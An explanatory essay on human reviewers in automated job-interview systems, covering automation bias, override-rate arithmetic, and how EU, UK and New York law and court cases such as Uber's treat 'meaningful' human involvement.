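# Human reviewers in automated interview systems: what they add and what they conceal

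## How automated interviews work and where people take part

An automated interview pipeline is a hiring process in which software conducts the job interview, scores it, or does both, before a person decides. The software may phone an applicant and talk for 15 minutes, or it may grade answers that the applicant recorded alone at home. Employers adopted these systems because applications have multiplied, partly due to AI writing tools, while recruiting teams have stayed small. *The Rise of the AI Interviewers*, a July 2026 article from SHRM, the American association for personnel managers, reports that adoption is strongest in high-volume hiring, such as frontline jobs and campus recruiting.

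Many employers keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person must or can act before an automated output takes effect. The reviewer is the person who sees the output on a candidate and can accept or change it. An override is a decision that departs from the software's recommendation. Reviewers may catch the software's mistakes, or they may mainly make the process easier for applicants, courts and regulators to accept. Their effect depends a good deal on the stage at which they review and what they see.

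Most figures on how common AI interviews are come from companies that sell to employers or job seekers, so they deserve some suspicion. Mearian (2025), in *Employers are Using AI to Interview You*, reported a survey by the testing company TestGorilla in which 21% of US organisations used generative AI for at least the first interview. In another 2025 survey, by the site Resume.org, 57% of companies used AI in hiring, 34% of those used it for interviews, and half of that group let it conduct them, which comes to about 10% of all companies (HR Tech Feed, *1 in 3 Companies Anticipate AI Running Their Entire Hiring Process*). A reasonable guess for 2025 is therefore between a tenth and a fifth of US employers. Applicants encounter these systems more often than that, presumably because the employers that use them interview a lot of people. *63% of Job Seekers Have Faced an AI Interview* (2026),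 a survey of 2,950 active job seekers by the hiring-software company Greenhouse, found that the share had risen 13 points in six months.

### From application to offer

*Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) studied the recruitment platform micro1. Before someone applies for a junior software job there, the platform turns the employer's job description into a list of skills and an interview plan. The applicant then sends a résumé, and software scores it by comparing its keywords with the job. One junior position drew 34,493 applications, which helps explain why nobody reads them all carefully.

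The candidate then receives an invitation to an interview with the software, which lasts 30 to 40 minutes and includes a short coding task. The system asks an opening question about each skill on its list and generates follow-up questions as she answers. Afterwards, an AI language model reads the transcript and her code and grades each skill on a four-point scale from "Not Familiar" to "Senior". The recruiter receives a report with the grades, an overall score from 0 to 100, an automated proctoring score, and a link to the video and full transcript.

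The recruiter then chooses a shortlist. They follow no fixed rule, and the length of the list depends on how many interview slots the next stage has. A hiring manager, who often works in the team with the vacancy, interviews the shortlisted applicants and passes or fails them. In many cases this takes several rounds. If our applicant passes, she gets an offer.

### Kinds of automated interview

Her interview was a live conversation, and the software scored it. Neither feature requires the other.

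In a one-way recorded interview, the applicant answers set questions into a camera or microphone, and a recruiter, a program or both can evaluate the recording later. A live system can ask the applicant to explain an unclear answer, which a one-way recording doesn't allow. The voice agent studied in *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) repeats three steps: speech recognition turns the applicant's words into text, a language model composes a reply, and a speech synthesiser reads the reply aloud. Other products hold the conversation by chat or video. One vendor told SHRM that it recommends a plain phone call for nurses and truck drivers, and that animated avatars had lowered candidates' satisfaction.

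It matters to the reviewer whether the software scores interviews as well as conducting them. Jabarian and Henkel's agent only conducts them. It phones applicants for call-centre jobs in the Philippines, says at the start that it is an AI, and tells them that a human recruiter will evaluate the interview and decide. It follows the same guide as the human interviewers, which has up to 14 topics. The applicant then takes a test of language and analytical skills. A recruiter reviews the transcript, audio and test results, rates the interview on a three-point scale, writes a short justification and decides whether the applicant passes.

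That recruiter makes the first judgement of the candidate, so there is no recommendation to override, though the agent can still introduce errors by skipping a topic or mishearing an answer. On micro1's platform, the recruiter sees a set of grades first and then decides whether to depart from them. An override rate, the share of reviewed cases in which the reviewer departs from the recommendation, applies only to this second arrangement.

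Written summaries fall in between. A summary contains no score, but a person or software has selected what mattered in the conversation. SHRM's article warns that hiring managers may treat AI-written summaries as if they were decisions.

### Where a person can act

People can first take part before any candidate appears, when the criteria are set. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, interviewed 22 recruiting professionals in the US and found that generative AI is also used at this stage, to help write job qualifications and the rubrics for judging interviews. A recruiter who later checks a candidate against such a rubric is applying standards that the software helped to write.

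After the interview, the reviewer can read the software's score and can watch the recording to check whether that score was right. According to Aka and colleagues, recruiters on micro1's platform typically do not use the link to the video and transcript.

The shortlist and the final decision come next. Most of the sorting is over by the final decision, which is where people tend to look for human control. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, distinguishes how much of the workflow a system may carry out from who has the final say on employment. It also labels automated decisions at an intermediate stage separately from those at the end. The distinction is useful because a company can truthfully state that a human makes every hiring decision while software makes a large share of the rejections. In the Philippine firm, an algorithm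 gives online applicants an "engagement score" for the amount of detail in their first form, and the firm screens out those below a threshold before any interview, so the recruiter making the final decision never considers them.

The last point at which a person can take part is when an applicant complains. The person who reviews the complaint acts after the decision has taken effect, so they aren't strictly a human in the loop, though they may still correct a mistake. But applicants must first suspect a mistake, and those who get a rejection email without a score have little information to judge by.

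### The reviewer as a control component

A control component is the part of a system meant to detect and correct errors in the other parts. Calling a reviewer a control component implies that the review corrects errors, but a person can sit at every stage and sign every rejection without correcting any. Similarly, a Council of Europe document on automated decisions defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions. Nominal review is review that exists on paper but does not affect decisions. It can still provide legitimation, which means making a decision system more legally acceptable or more acceptable to the people it judges, whether or not its decisions improve.

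To do the job, a reviewer first needs information beyond the score. Someone who sees only "62 out of 100" cannot tell whether that score is correct. The recording and transcript can provide this information, as can a test that the interview software did not grade.

In one of the experiments by Aka and colleagues, the largest batch that a recruiter received was 266 candidates. At 30 to 40 minutes per interview, watching every recording in full would take between 133 and 177 hours, or more than three working weeks, which would defeat the purpose of automating the interview. A reviewer therefore has to sample, and the software's own score is the natural guide to which recordings to watch. The law firm DLA Piper describes the usual result, in which a governance document puts a person "in the loop" but the real workflow gives that person limited time.

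On micro1's platform, generalist recruiters choose the shortlist, while the hiring managers are the experts in the field. If the software wrongly grades someone "Not Familiar" with a programming language, the hiring manager is the person best able to notice, but only meets the candidates on the shortlist.

The reviewer also needs authority. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, asks in *Meaningful human involvement* whether a person can exercise real influence over the decision before it applies, and has the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. According to a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild, *Effective Human Oversight of Automated Decision Making Systems* (2025), the European Union's data protection supervisor adds that operators should be able to act independently "without fear of repercussions". If recruiters must explain every override but never an agreement,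 they have a good reason not to use their formal authority.

### Automation bias

Even a reviewer with all of this may show automation bias, which means giving an automated output more weight than it deserves and so letting its errors through. This bias produces two kinds of mistake. An error of commission is acting on a wrong output, as when the software misinterprets an accent and gives a low score, and the recruiter rejects the candidate although the recording is clear. An error of omission is missing something because the system did not flag it, as when a candidate is plainly reading answers off a second screen and the recruiter overlooks it because it isn't in the report.

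The idea of automation bias comes from aviation. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) recounts a 1992 simulator study of pilots dealing with an engine fire. An automated checklist gave the wrong instruction, to shut down the engine that was not burning, and 75% of the pilots using it did so. Among pilots using a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake. Later in the decade, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of airliners with modern cockpits. Their paper, *Automation Bias*, defined the bias as both kinds of error, arising when people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In other words, pilots rely on the computer instead of checking the instruments themselves.

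*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which eighty students did a simplified flight task with 100 events to respond to. Some had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended actions. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that their other instruments were always correct. On six events the aid stayed silent, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six others the aid gave a wrong instruction, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these. Students with the aid still responded correctly to more events overall, 88.67 against 83.68. The aid raised the total score but also caused mistakes that people working alone would rarely have made. An automated interview scorer could do the same, and an employer who looked only at the average would miss those mistakes.

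Agreeing with the software is not in itself a sign of bias. Suppose a system recommends 100 rejections, 90 of them correct, and the reviewer confirms all 100. The 90 correct agreements are good decisions. Only the other ten could show bias, and Jovchevski and colleagues also require that the reviewer had access to evidence against the output. A pilot who follows a wrong instruction shows automation bias if the instruments visibly contradict it, but not if no contrary evidence was available. They also exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload. By that standard, a recruiter who sees only a score, or who has one afternoon to review a thousand files, is not biased. The review still fails as a safeguard, but the fault lies with whoever designed the job.

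A low override rate therefore proves very little, because it could result from excellent software or from a reviewer who never opens a file. Telling the two apart requires knowing which recommendations were wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the correct outcome is hard or impossible to establish for many decisions under human oversight. The problem is especially bad in hiring, where nobody finds out how a rejected applicant would have done in the job.

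### Algorithm aversion and selective adherence

Reviewers can also err in the other direction, by giving an automated output less weight than it deserves. This is called algorithm aversion, a term from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In several of the paper's experiments, participants played admissions officers and forecast how business-school students would do. They could tie their pay to a statistical model or to human forecasts. Those who had seen the model perform, and so make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human. Other researchers often cite the paper as proof that people dislike algorithms in general, but Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) object in *Algorithm appreciation* that it is about the narrower effect of seeing an algorithm err. That effect may be the relevant one for hiring, because a recruiter who uses the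 same scoring tool every day will eventually see it badly misjudge someone. An averse reviewer overrides the tool often and so looks independent, but rejects good recommendations along with bad ones.

Selective adherence is following a recommendation mainly when it agrees with what the reviewer already prefers. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) tested for it using predictions of teachers' performance. They were concerned that people would defer to a poor prediction more readily when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Selective adherence is harder to spot than the other two because the reviewer's override rate can be consistent with careful checking. A recruiter might override a fifth of all recommendations, but always in favour of the kind of candidate they already liked.

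## What laws, vendors and scholars say the human is for

People who ask for a human in the loop have different jobs in mind, and a reviewer can be good at one and useless at another. One job is catching the software's mistakes. A legislator may want someone who can explain a rejection, while an employer may want someone to point to when a rejected applicant sues.

In *Humans in the Loop*, the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) complain that policymakers rarely explain what they want the person in an automated system to do, so nobody can judge whether adding the person has worked. They describe nine roles, which can overlap. Their own examples come from fields such as medicine, aviation and welfare, and the right-hand column below applies the roles to job interviews.

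| Role | Why the person is there | In an interview pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | To fix errors, allow for special circumstances or counter bias | Notices that the software misheard an answer |
| Resilience | To take over when the system fails | Holds the interviews when the voice agent breaks down |
| Justificatory | To give reasons | Tells a rejected applicant what was missing |
| Dignitary | To spare people judgement by machine alone | Considers the applicant as a person before rejecting her |
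| Accountability | To answer for the decision | Signs the rejection and defends it later |
| Stand-in | To show that someone has done something about the risks | Appears in the compliance documents |
| Friction | To slow the process down | Holds back a batch of 5,000 rejections |
| "Warm body" | To keep a job | Stays employed as a recruiter |
| Interface | To connect the system with its users | Helps an applicant who can't follow the software |

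Hearing objections has no separate row in the table. Crootof and colleagues treat it as part of giving reasons and respecting dignity, since an applicant can hardly contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it.

Correcting scores involves more than fixing plain mistakes. A scoring rule that works in general can be wrong for one person, as when an applicant pauses for a long time because of a stammer and the software scores the pause as a lack of knowledge. The tool can also be biased, for instance against everyone with a certain accent, which a reviewer will only notice after seeing many cases.

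Crootof and colleagues cite Michigan's unemployment agency, which used software that accused people of fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds without anyone checking. A later audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those a human had reviewed. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so human review may not explain the whole gap. Even if it does, the reviewers still approved many false accusations.

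The paper also criticises the usual reasoning for adding a person. A regulator notices that software lacks people's feel for context and puts a person beside it, hoping to get the strengths of both. Crootof and colleagues call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after engineers' old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". But the combination has weaknesses of its own. Supervising a system that is usually right, for example, requires long stretches of vigilance, and the flight-simulator experiments showed that people are bad at that.

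### "Solely" automated decisions in EU law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to face a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. The preamble gives online recruiting without any human intervention as an example, so job rejections count.

*Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (Levitina, 2024) explains that Article 22 of the GDPR works as a general ban with three exceptions: the automated decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises it. An employer that relies on the contract or on consent must still let the applicant ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the result.

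The word "solely" therefore matters a great deal, because the ban doesn't apply if a recruiter takes a real part in the decision. Levitina points out a further advantage for the employer, which may read the rules narrowly and conclude that, with a recruiter involved, it no longer has to tell applicants about the software or explain its logic. The applicant then has no way of finding out whether the recruiter really looked at her interview.

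Under guidelines from European data protection authorities, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider other information besides the software's output. If the reviewer routinely applies the automated result and has no real influence on it, the decision still counts as solely automated. This rules out the crudest nominal review, but Levitina objects that the GDPR sets no standard for the quality of the human's decisions. She warns of "compliance washing", where an organisation attends to the rule but neglects the people it should protect.

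A reviewer's involvement also counts only for the decisions she reviews. If an EU employer screened out applicants by "engagement score" before any interview, as the Philippine call-centre firm does, it could hardly argue that those rejections were human decisions because a recruiter was involved at the end of the process.

Splitting the work between two companies doesn't help either. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay, and banks use the scores when deciding on loans. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in case C-634/21, that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the customer would have a right to an explanation only from the bank, which couldn't give one, even though the agency could.

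The court's reasoning extends naturally to a vendor that grades interviews and sends the grades to an employer. If the employer draws strongly on the grades, the grading may fall under Article 22, no matter who signs the rejection letter. The court did not quantify "strongly", so the threshold is open to dispute. But a recruiter who shortlists from the grades without opening the recordings, as recruiters on micro1's platform typically do, would have a weak case that Article 22 does not apply.

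### Uber's reviewers in court

A Dutch court examined a review process of this kind after Uber deactivated four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud and the drivers argued that a computer had made the decision. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the case, Uber replied that its software only flagged suspicious activity, using dozens of rules, and that members of its risk team then investigated. Internal protocols required these employees to look at facts beyond the software's information. Two of them had to agree before Uber deactivated an account.

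On paper, this arrangement is better than that of most interview pipelines. The Dutch law firm De Clercq reports that in 2021 the Amsterdam district court accepted it as meaningful human intervention, based on Uber's explanation. In April 2023 the Court of Appeal disagreed about three of the four drivers. Uber had not explained how the employees influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or given them a chance to respond. According to WageIndicator's summary of the court's reasoning, *April 2023*, Uber had also failed to show that the review was "much more than a purely symbolic act". The court had no examples or figures for cases in which the risk team talked to a driver before making the final decision.

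Uber had interviewed the remaining driver before the deactivation, and for that driver the court accepted that a human had probably intervened.

The two courts considered the same two-person review, but the district court accepted the company's description of it, while the appeal court asked for evidence. This should worry an employer that has a written review policy but no records of what its recruiters did. But the appeal court didn't ask whether the risk team was right about the fraud. Unlike the others, the remaining driver had a conversation with the company. That is evidence of a hearing, but much weaker evidence that anyone corrected the software's errors, because a company can interview someone and then do whatever the software recommended.

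In related cases against Uber and its competitor Ola, the court also treated several other processes as automated decisions, including assigning rides and calculating fraud scores. Eurofound, the EU agency for working conditions, reports that Uber later had to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply.

Companies can be fined far more for having no reviewer at all. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French data protection authority, reports that its Dutch counterpart fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026. The Dutch regulator had found a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber blocked drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings. Uber is contesting this. A Reuters report carried by Euronext quotes the company as saying that it never automated permanent deactivations and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021.

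The same regulator's March 2025 draft definition of meaningful intervention requires assessors to have genuine authority to overrule the algorithm and to use that authority when warranted, according to the trade publication PPC Land. A recruiter who never overrides bad scores would fail this test despite having the authority to do so, but applying the test requires someone to know which scores were bad.

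### The British version

The UK inherited Article 22 and rewrote it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. An organisation judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision rests on profiling (the automated evaluation of personal characteristics), which clearly includes interview scoring.

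The Act also relaxed the ban. Unless the decision uses sensitive data, such as information on health or ethnic origin, an employer may now reject people automatically if it tells them about the decision and lets them comment, contest it and obtain human intervention. In most cases, therefore, having a reviewer only frees a British employer from these safeguards, whereas an EU employer might need one to use the software at all.

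The ICO's test is whether the reviewer has real influence over the decision before it applies. Someone who handles only complaints can satisfy the applicant's right to human intervention, but that doesn't make the original rejection a human decision. The ICO had already warned in its 2020 guidance that the rules still apply to a decision that a person has merely "rubber-stamped".

### The EU's AI Act

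The AI Act classes AI systems for recruitment as high-risk, and Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), a lawyers' briefing, lists systems that evaluate job interviews among the typical examples. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 directly address the argument that a human makes the final decision. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* explains that human involvement doesn't change the classification by itself. It can only help to show that the system does something minor, such as a narrow procedural task or preparatory work. Scheduling interviews might count as minor, but it's hard to see how grading the answers could.

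The AI Act's high-risk rules don't apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force six days earlier and postponed the rules for recruitment systems to 2 December 2027 (Mondaq, *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The European Commission's official timeline gives the same date. Until then, European employers can use interview software without meeting the Act's human oversight requirements, though the GDPR still applies.

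Those requirements are in Article 14. The provider, the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, disregard or override its output, and stop it. The article also names automation bias and requires the provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it. Under Article 26, the deployer, here the employer, must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

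Laux and Ruschemeier believe that the AI Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, and they found little in the legislative history to explain why lawmakers chose automation bias and left out others, such as algorithm aversion. Article 14 places the awareness duty on the provider alone. Laux and Ruschemeier think the provider is the wrong party, or at least only one of those that should have the duty. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the employer controls the reviewer's workload, training, working conditions and accountability, which also affect automation bias.

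A provider could try to comply by printing a reminder above each score that recruiters may trust it too much. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat such a notice as enough. They argue that the duty should be read as requiring measures that make automation bias less likely, and they want the technical standards under the Act to refer to current research. Research on the bias supports them, since it persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the output.

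Laux and Ruschemeier also worry about the opposite failure, in which reviewers override the system too often. To be safe, a provider might design its system to present its results as uncertain, which would encourage such overrides. The provider would lose little, but in hiring, the employer would lose good candidates, and some applicants whom the software had assessed correctly would lose jobs. They suggest that the Act may implicitly accept these losses, because when people make the mistakes, they at least keep the power to decide.

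### New York's test of how much the score counts

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since 2023, covers tools whose output, such as a score or recommendation, serves to "substantially assist or replace" an employer's discretion in hiring or promotion. The city's rules define this phrase narrowly. An employer meets the test if it relies on the score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors, including a person's judgement. The employer must then get an independent audit of the tool for bias by sex and race, and notify candidates.

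The law gives the reviewer no duties and doesn't require competence, time or access to the recording. But having a reviewer can free the employer from the audit and notice requirements, provided the recruiter treats the interview score as one factor among several and gives it no more weight than the others.

The employer describes how much weight recruiters give to a score, but that weighing happens in the recruiter's head. An employer can honestly instruct recruiters to treat the score as one of four equal criteria, and they may still judge the other three after seeing it. Automation bias would then push the process over the legal threshold without anyone noticing. The audit wouldn't reveal this, because it examines the tool's results for different groups and not the recruiter's behaviour.

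### What vendors claim

Companies that sell these systems have a commercial reason to describe the human role reassuringly. Sapia.ai, an Australian company that sells AI interviews by chat, is an exception. In *Rethinking human-in-the-loop for AI in hiring*, it calls ordinary human review at high volume "performance theatre" and describes recruiters clicking through hundreds of scored candidates in an afternoon without the context to challenge anything.

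This is a striking admission for someone in the business, but it also serves the company's interests. Sapia.ai argues that human expertise belongs mostly at the design stage, where specialists define the criteria and test the system, and that recruiters should step in where their judgement matters most. It presents its own products as the way to arrange this, and customers who accept the argument will need fewer reviewers and more software.

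The company imagines an employer that has tens of thousands of candidates a year and spends three minutes reviewing each. For 20,000 candidates that comes to 1,000 hours, about half of one recruiter's working year, which an employer of this size could surely afford. Three minutes is enough to read a transcript summary and check an answer or two, but not to watch a half-hour interview. The criticism therefore holds for full checking, but it doesn't prove that all review at this scale must be for show.

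Sapia.ai's remedy for rubber-stamping is to explain every score with evidence from the interview. This would at least give the reviewer something to check, but there is experimental evidence that an explanation can also make a wrong score more convincing.

Developers of other scoring tools have long made a related claim, that the customer's staff will deal with any errors. Northpointe developed COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will be arrested again. The company acknowledged that the program could make mistakes but left the customer's staff to correct them, writing that they should "override the computed risk as appropriate".

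### Green's case against relying on oversight

That quotation comes from the 41 documents collected for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022). They concern how public bodies should use algorithms, and include laws, official guidance and papers about two controversial risk-scoring tools. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, as the GDPR does, fourteen emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input.

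Green argues that all these policies assume people can oversee algorithms, and that nobody had properly examined this assumption. Restrictions on "solely" automated decisions are the easiest to criticize, because a token reviewer is enough to comply with them. Giving reviewers discretion isn't enough either, since people often accept wrong outputs and override right ones. London police officers checking matches from a live facial recognition system judged three times as many to be correct as actually were. American judges regularly departed from risk scores, but often to detain people the tool had recommended for release, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

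Green reads "meaningful" review as requiring that reviewers be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand it and weigh all the relevant information. Judges can already disagree, with the results just described. In several experiments, explanations meant to help people understand an algorithm increased their trust in its recommendations even when these were wrong. When weighing information, people tend to give more attention to whatever the algorithm emphasises, often without realising it.

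Some official guidance treats it as a sign that the process is really automated if a reviewer agrees with the system too often. Green thinks this is misguided, because frequent overrides don't improve decisions if reviewers override the wrong cases. An employer could satisfy such guidance by having recruiters reverse one in ten recommendations at random.

Green's second argument is that these policies make bad algorithms acceptable to the public if human oversight doesn't work but everyone assumes that it does. Austria's public employment service uses an algorithm to help decide what support job seekers should get. It has praised the system as objective and precise, but when critics objected, it described the same system as a mere "second opinion" that a person reviews. An employer can likewise tell its board that interview software's scores are better than recruiters' judgement, while telling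 applicants that the scores only inform that judgement.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court's reasoning had a similar problem in 2016, when it allowed judges to use COMPAS risk scores in sentencing. It upheld the sentence in the case partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. That reason only applies when the score doesn't change the sentence, and if it never does, using it is pointless.

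Green wrote about governments, though he notes that much of the analysis applies elsewhere. I expect the argument about legitimation to apply well to job interviews.

 Employers, like public agencies, must justify the software to the people who pay for it and defend it to the people it judges.

The argument about ability is less certain. It rests partly on the premise that the system predicts better than the person overseeing it, which is an open question for any given interview product. A recruiter with a recording can also catch some errors, such as a garbled transcript, without predicting anything. Green himself cites a study of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. His claim that people can't oversee algorithms *reliably* is easier to defend than the claim that they can't do it at all.

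Green proposes to replace human oversight with institutional oversight as the main safeguard. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify in writing that the algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that the planned human review works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency couldn't use the algorithm without approval. If an algorithm is too unreliable to use alone, Green would allow it with a human reviewer only if there is evidence that the reviewer helps.

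The first stage transfers easily to private employers, but the second doesn't, because they have no electorate to approve their plans. A regulator could require an employer to show that its recruiters catch errors planted in a sample of interview reports, which would be much more informative than a policy document naming the reviewer.

### Apparent involvement and misplaced blame

In *Strange Loops* (2019), Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser distinguish between whether a human is actually involved in a decision and whether one appears to be. Some services that look automated depend on hidden workers, and some decisions that look human are automatic. They call the second case "skeuomorphic" humanity, after design features that imitate an older object, like the shutter click of a phone camera. In a passage that Crootof and colleagues quote, they describe a real person with no meaningful influence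 as "an ornamental aspect of the system's interface".

The false appearance of human review is itself harmful because people act on it. An applicant who believes that a recruiter watched her interview will probably take a rejection as a judgement of her answers. If she knew that only software had graded them, she might wonder whether a problem with her microphone had affected her score. The public also can't easily debate how much hiring to automate if automated hiring looks like hiring done by people.

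A reviewer with no real influence can also be blamed when the system fails. Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because, like the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, they absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the people who chose it. Green describes how Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The vendors blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

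*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues more generally that many of these arrangements fail for reasons outside the human's control, and that the law should avoid making the human a scapegoat. In hiring, the obvious scapegoat is a recruiter who confirmed 300 rejections in an afternoon because her manager gave her no more time. If the rejections turn out to be discriminatory, the vendor can say that a human at the employer made the decisions, and the employer can blame her. Unlike mistakes in policing and aviation, however, a wrongful rejection seldom causes a visible accident, so most of the time nobody is blamed.

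### Reasons other than accuracy

Green's evidence is mostly about whether people improve decisions, and some defenders of human review would reply that this was never its only purpose. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together? Human oversight as means to achieve fairness*, discuss two reasons for human oversight besides correcting bias and error. A person can be accountable in a way software can't, because only a person can be liable or be deterred by the prospect of liability. A person can also bring empathy. Their example is a teacher who talks to a failing student, discovers an undiagnosed learning disability or trouble at home, and offers more time or support.

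The reply is right about the purposes, but it is a weak defence of nominal review. The teacher helps because she talks to the student. If she saw only a column of marks, she would have no basis for empathy. Accountability also has conditions. Crootof and colleagues think a reviewer may legitimately bear responsibility if she has the power, information, judgement and time to make the decision. Without these, she is in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, where she takes the blame for a decision she had little control over. And a recruiter who doesn't know why the software gave a low score can't explain the rejection and can only make up a plausible reason afterwards.

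Dignity is the harder case. The argument that a human reviewer makes a decision more humane seems more plausible if the reviewer has to do something for the applicant, such as consider her circumstances or let her object, which again requires time and information. Crootof and colleagues describe, without endorsing, a stronger version in which a human's mere presence is enough. On that version, even a reviewer who never opens a file does some good, but it is difficult to see what respect an applicant receives from someone who doesn't know that she exists.

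People may accept a decision more readily when a human reviewer is present, whatever the reviewer does. Crootof and colleagues cite a study in which people saw decisions as less legitimate as AI's role in them grew. Experiments on job applicants examine this effect directly, but applicants' acceptance shows only that they see the decision as legitimate and is not evidence that they were treated with respect.

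The reply does show that counting overrides is the wrong way to measure some of these jobs. The driver Uber interviewed still lost the account, but had been told the accusation and had spoken to a person before the decision. An employer could offer the same to applicants its software is about to reject. But because it automated interviews to handle large numbers of applicants, it would have to choose whom to hear, probably by using the software's score.

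## How to calculate whether a reviewer improves decisions

Of all the jobs people give a reviewer, correcting errors is the easiest to check with arithmetic. The calculation needs three numbers:

- e, the share of the software's decisions that are wrong
- d, the share of those wrong decisions that the reviewer reverses
- f, the share of the right decisions that the reviewer reverses

As a share of all cases, the reviewer fixes e·d and spoils (1 − e)·f. The net gain per case is therefore

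e·d − (1 − e)·f

Review improves decisions only if this is above zero, which means that d/f must be greater than (1 − e)/e.

If an employer's software passes or rejects 1,000 candidates and gets 100 of them wrong, e is 10%, so d must be more than nine times f, because there are nine right decisions to spoil for every wrong one to fix. More accurate software is harder for a reviewer to improve on. If e were 2%, d would have to be more than 49 times f.

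Two reviewers, Nora and Tom (also invented), each go through all 1,000 candidates and override 60 decisions. Nora often notices when a score doesn't fit the interview, while Tom picks his 60 at random.

| | Nora | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong decisions fixed | 40 | 6 |
| Right decisions spoiled | 20 | 54 |
| Net gain | +20 | −48 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 80 | 148 |

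Nora's d is 40% and her f is 2.2%, a ratio of 18. Tom's d and f are both 6%. Their override rates are identical, so an employer that monitored only those rates would think the two were equally good.

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) works out the general relationship between override rate and accuracy for two-way decisions such as pass or reject. If the software is right 90% of the time and the reviewer overrides 6% of its decisions, final accuracy can be anywhere from 84% to 96%. A reviewer who never overrides changes nothing, and one who overrides more than 200 of the 1,000 must lower accuracy, since at most 100 of those overrides can be right. The paper also proves that a reviewer who can't tell right recommendations from wrong ones can't be expected to beat software that is right more than half the time, so Tom would do least damage by never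 overriding it.

The formula counts every mistake equally. An employer that thinks rejecting a good candidate is worse than interviewing a weak one can multiply the number of each kind of mistake by a weight for how serious it is, which will change the break-even ratio.

### Agreement, accuracy and some real rates

Researchers have often measured reliance on AI without checking whether the AI was right. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight how often people switched to its answer. Neither measure shows whether people were right to agree or switch. The same is true of "weight of advice", which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as how far people shift their answer towards the AI's. A recruiter who first gives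 an interview 70, sees the software's score of 50 and settles on 60 has moved halfway, but the new score is an improvement only if the interview deserved less than 65.

Final accuracy is a better measure because it reflects both d and f, but it can rise without any improvement in the reviewer's judgement. Schoeffer and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which a system is right 70% of the time and reviewers follow half its recommendations at random, so their final accuracy is 50%. One kind of explanation raises accuracy to 60% by helping them choose which recommendations to reject. Another also raises it to 60%, but only because they now follow 90% of recommendations, and all their remaining overrides are wrong. An employer could likewise gain 48 correct decisions by telling Tom to stop overriding.

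Nora's 40% is a plausible value for d. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode 40.0% of incorrect AI advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. But a decent d helps little if f is high. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants with one form of AI assistance adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. If every refusal counts as an override, they overrode 39% of wrong suggestions (d) and 23% of right ones (f).

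Those rates come from 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence, and it got 76 of them wrong. When software makes that many errors in pass-or-reject decisions, a reviewer with those rates could do a lot of good. But among the invented employer's 1,000 candidates, the same rates would fix 39 decisions and spoil 207. Whether a reviewer improves decisions therefore depends on the software as well as the person, and an employer that upgrades its software may make a useful reviewer harmful.

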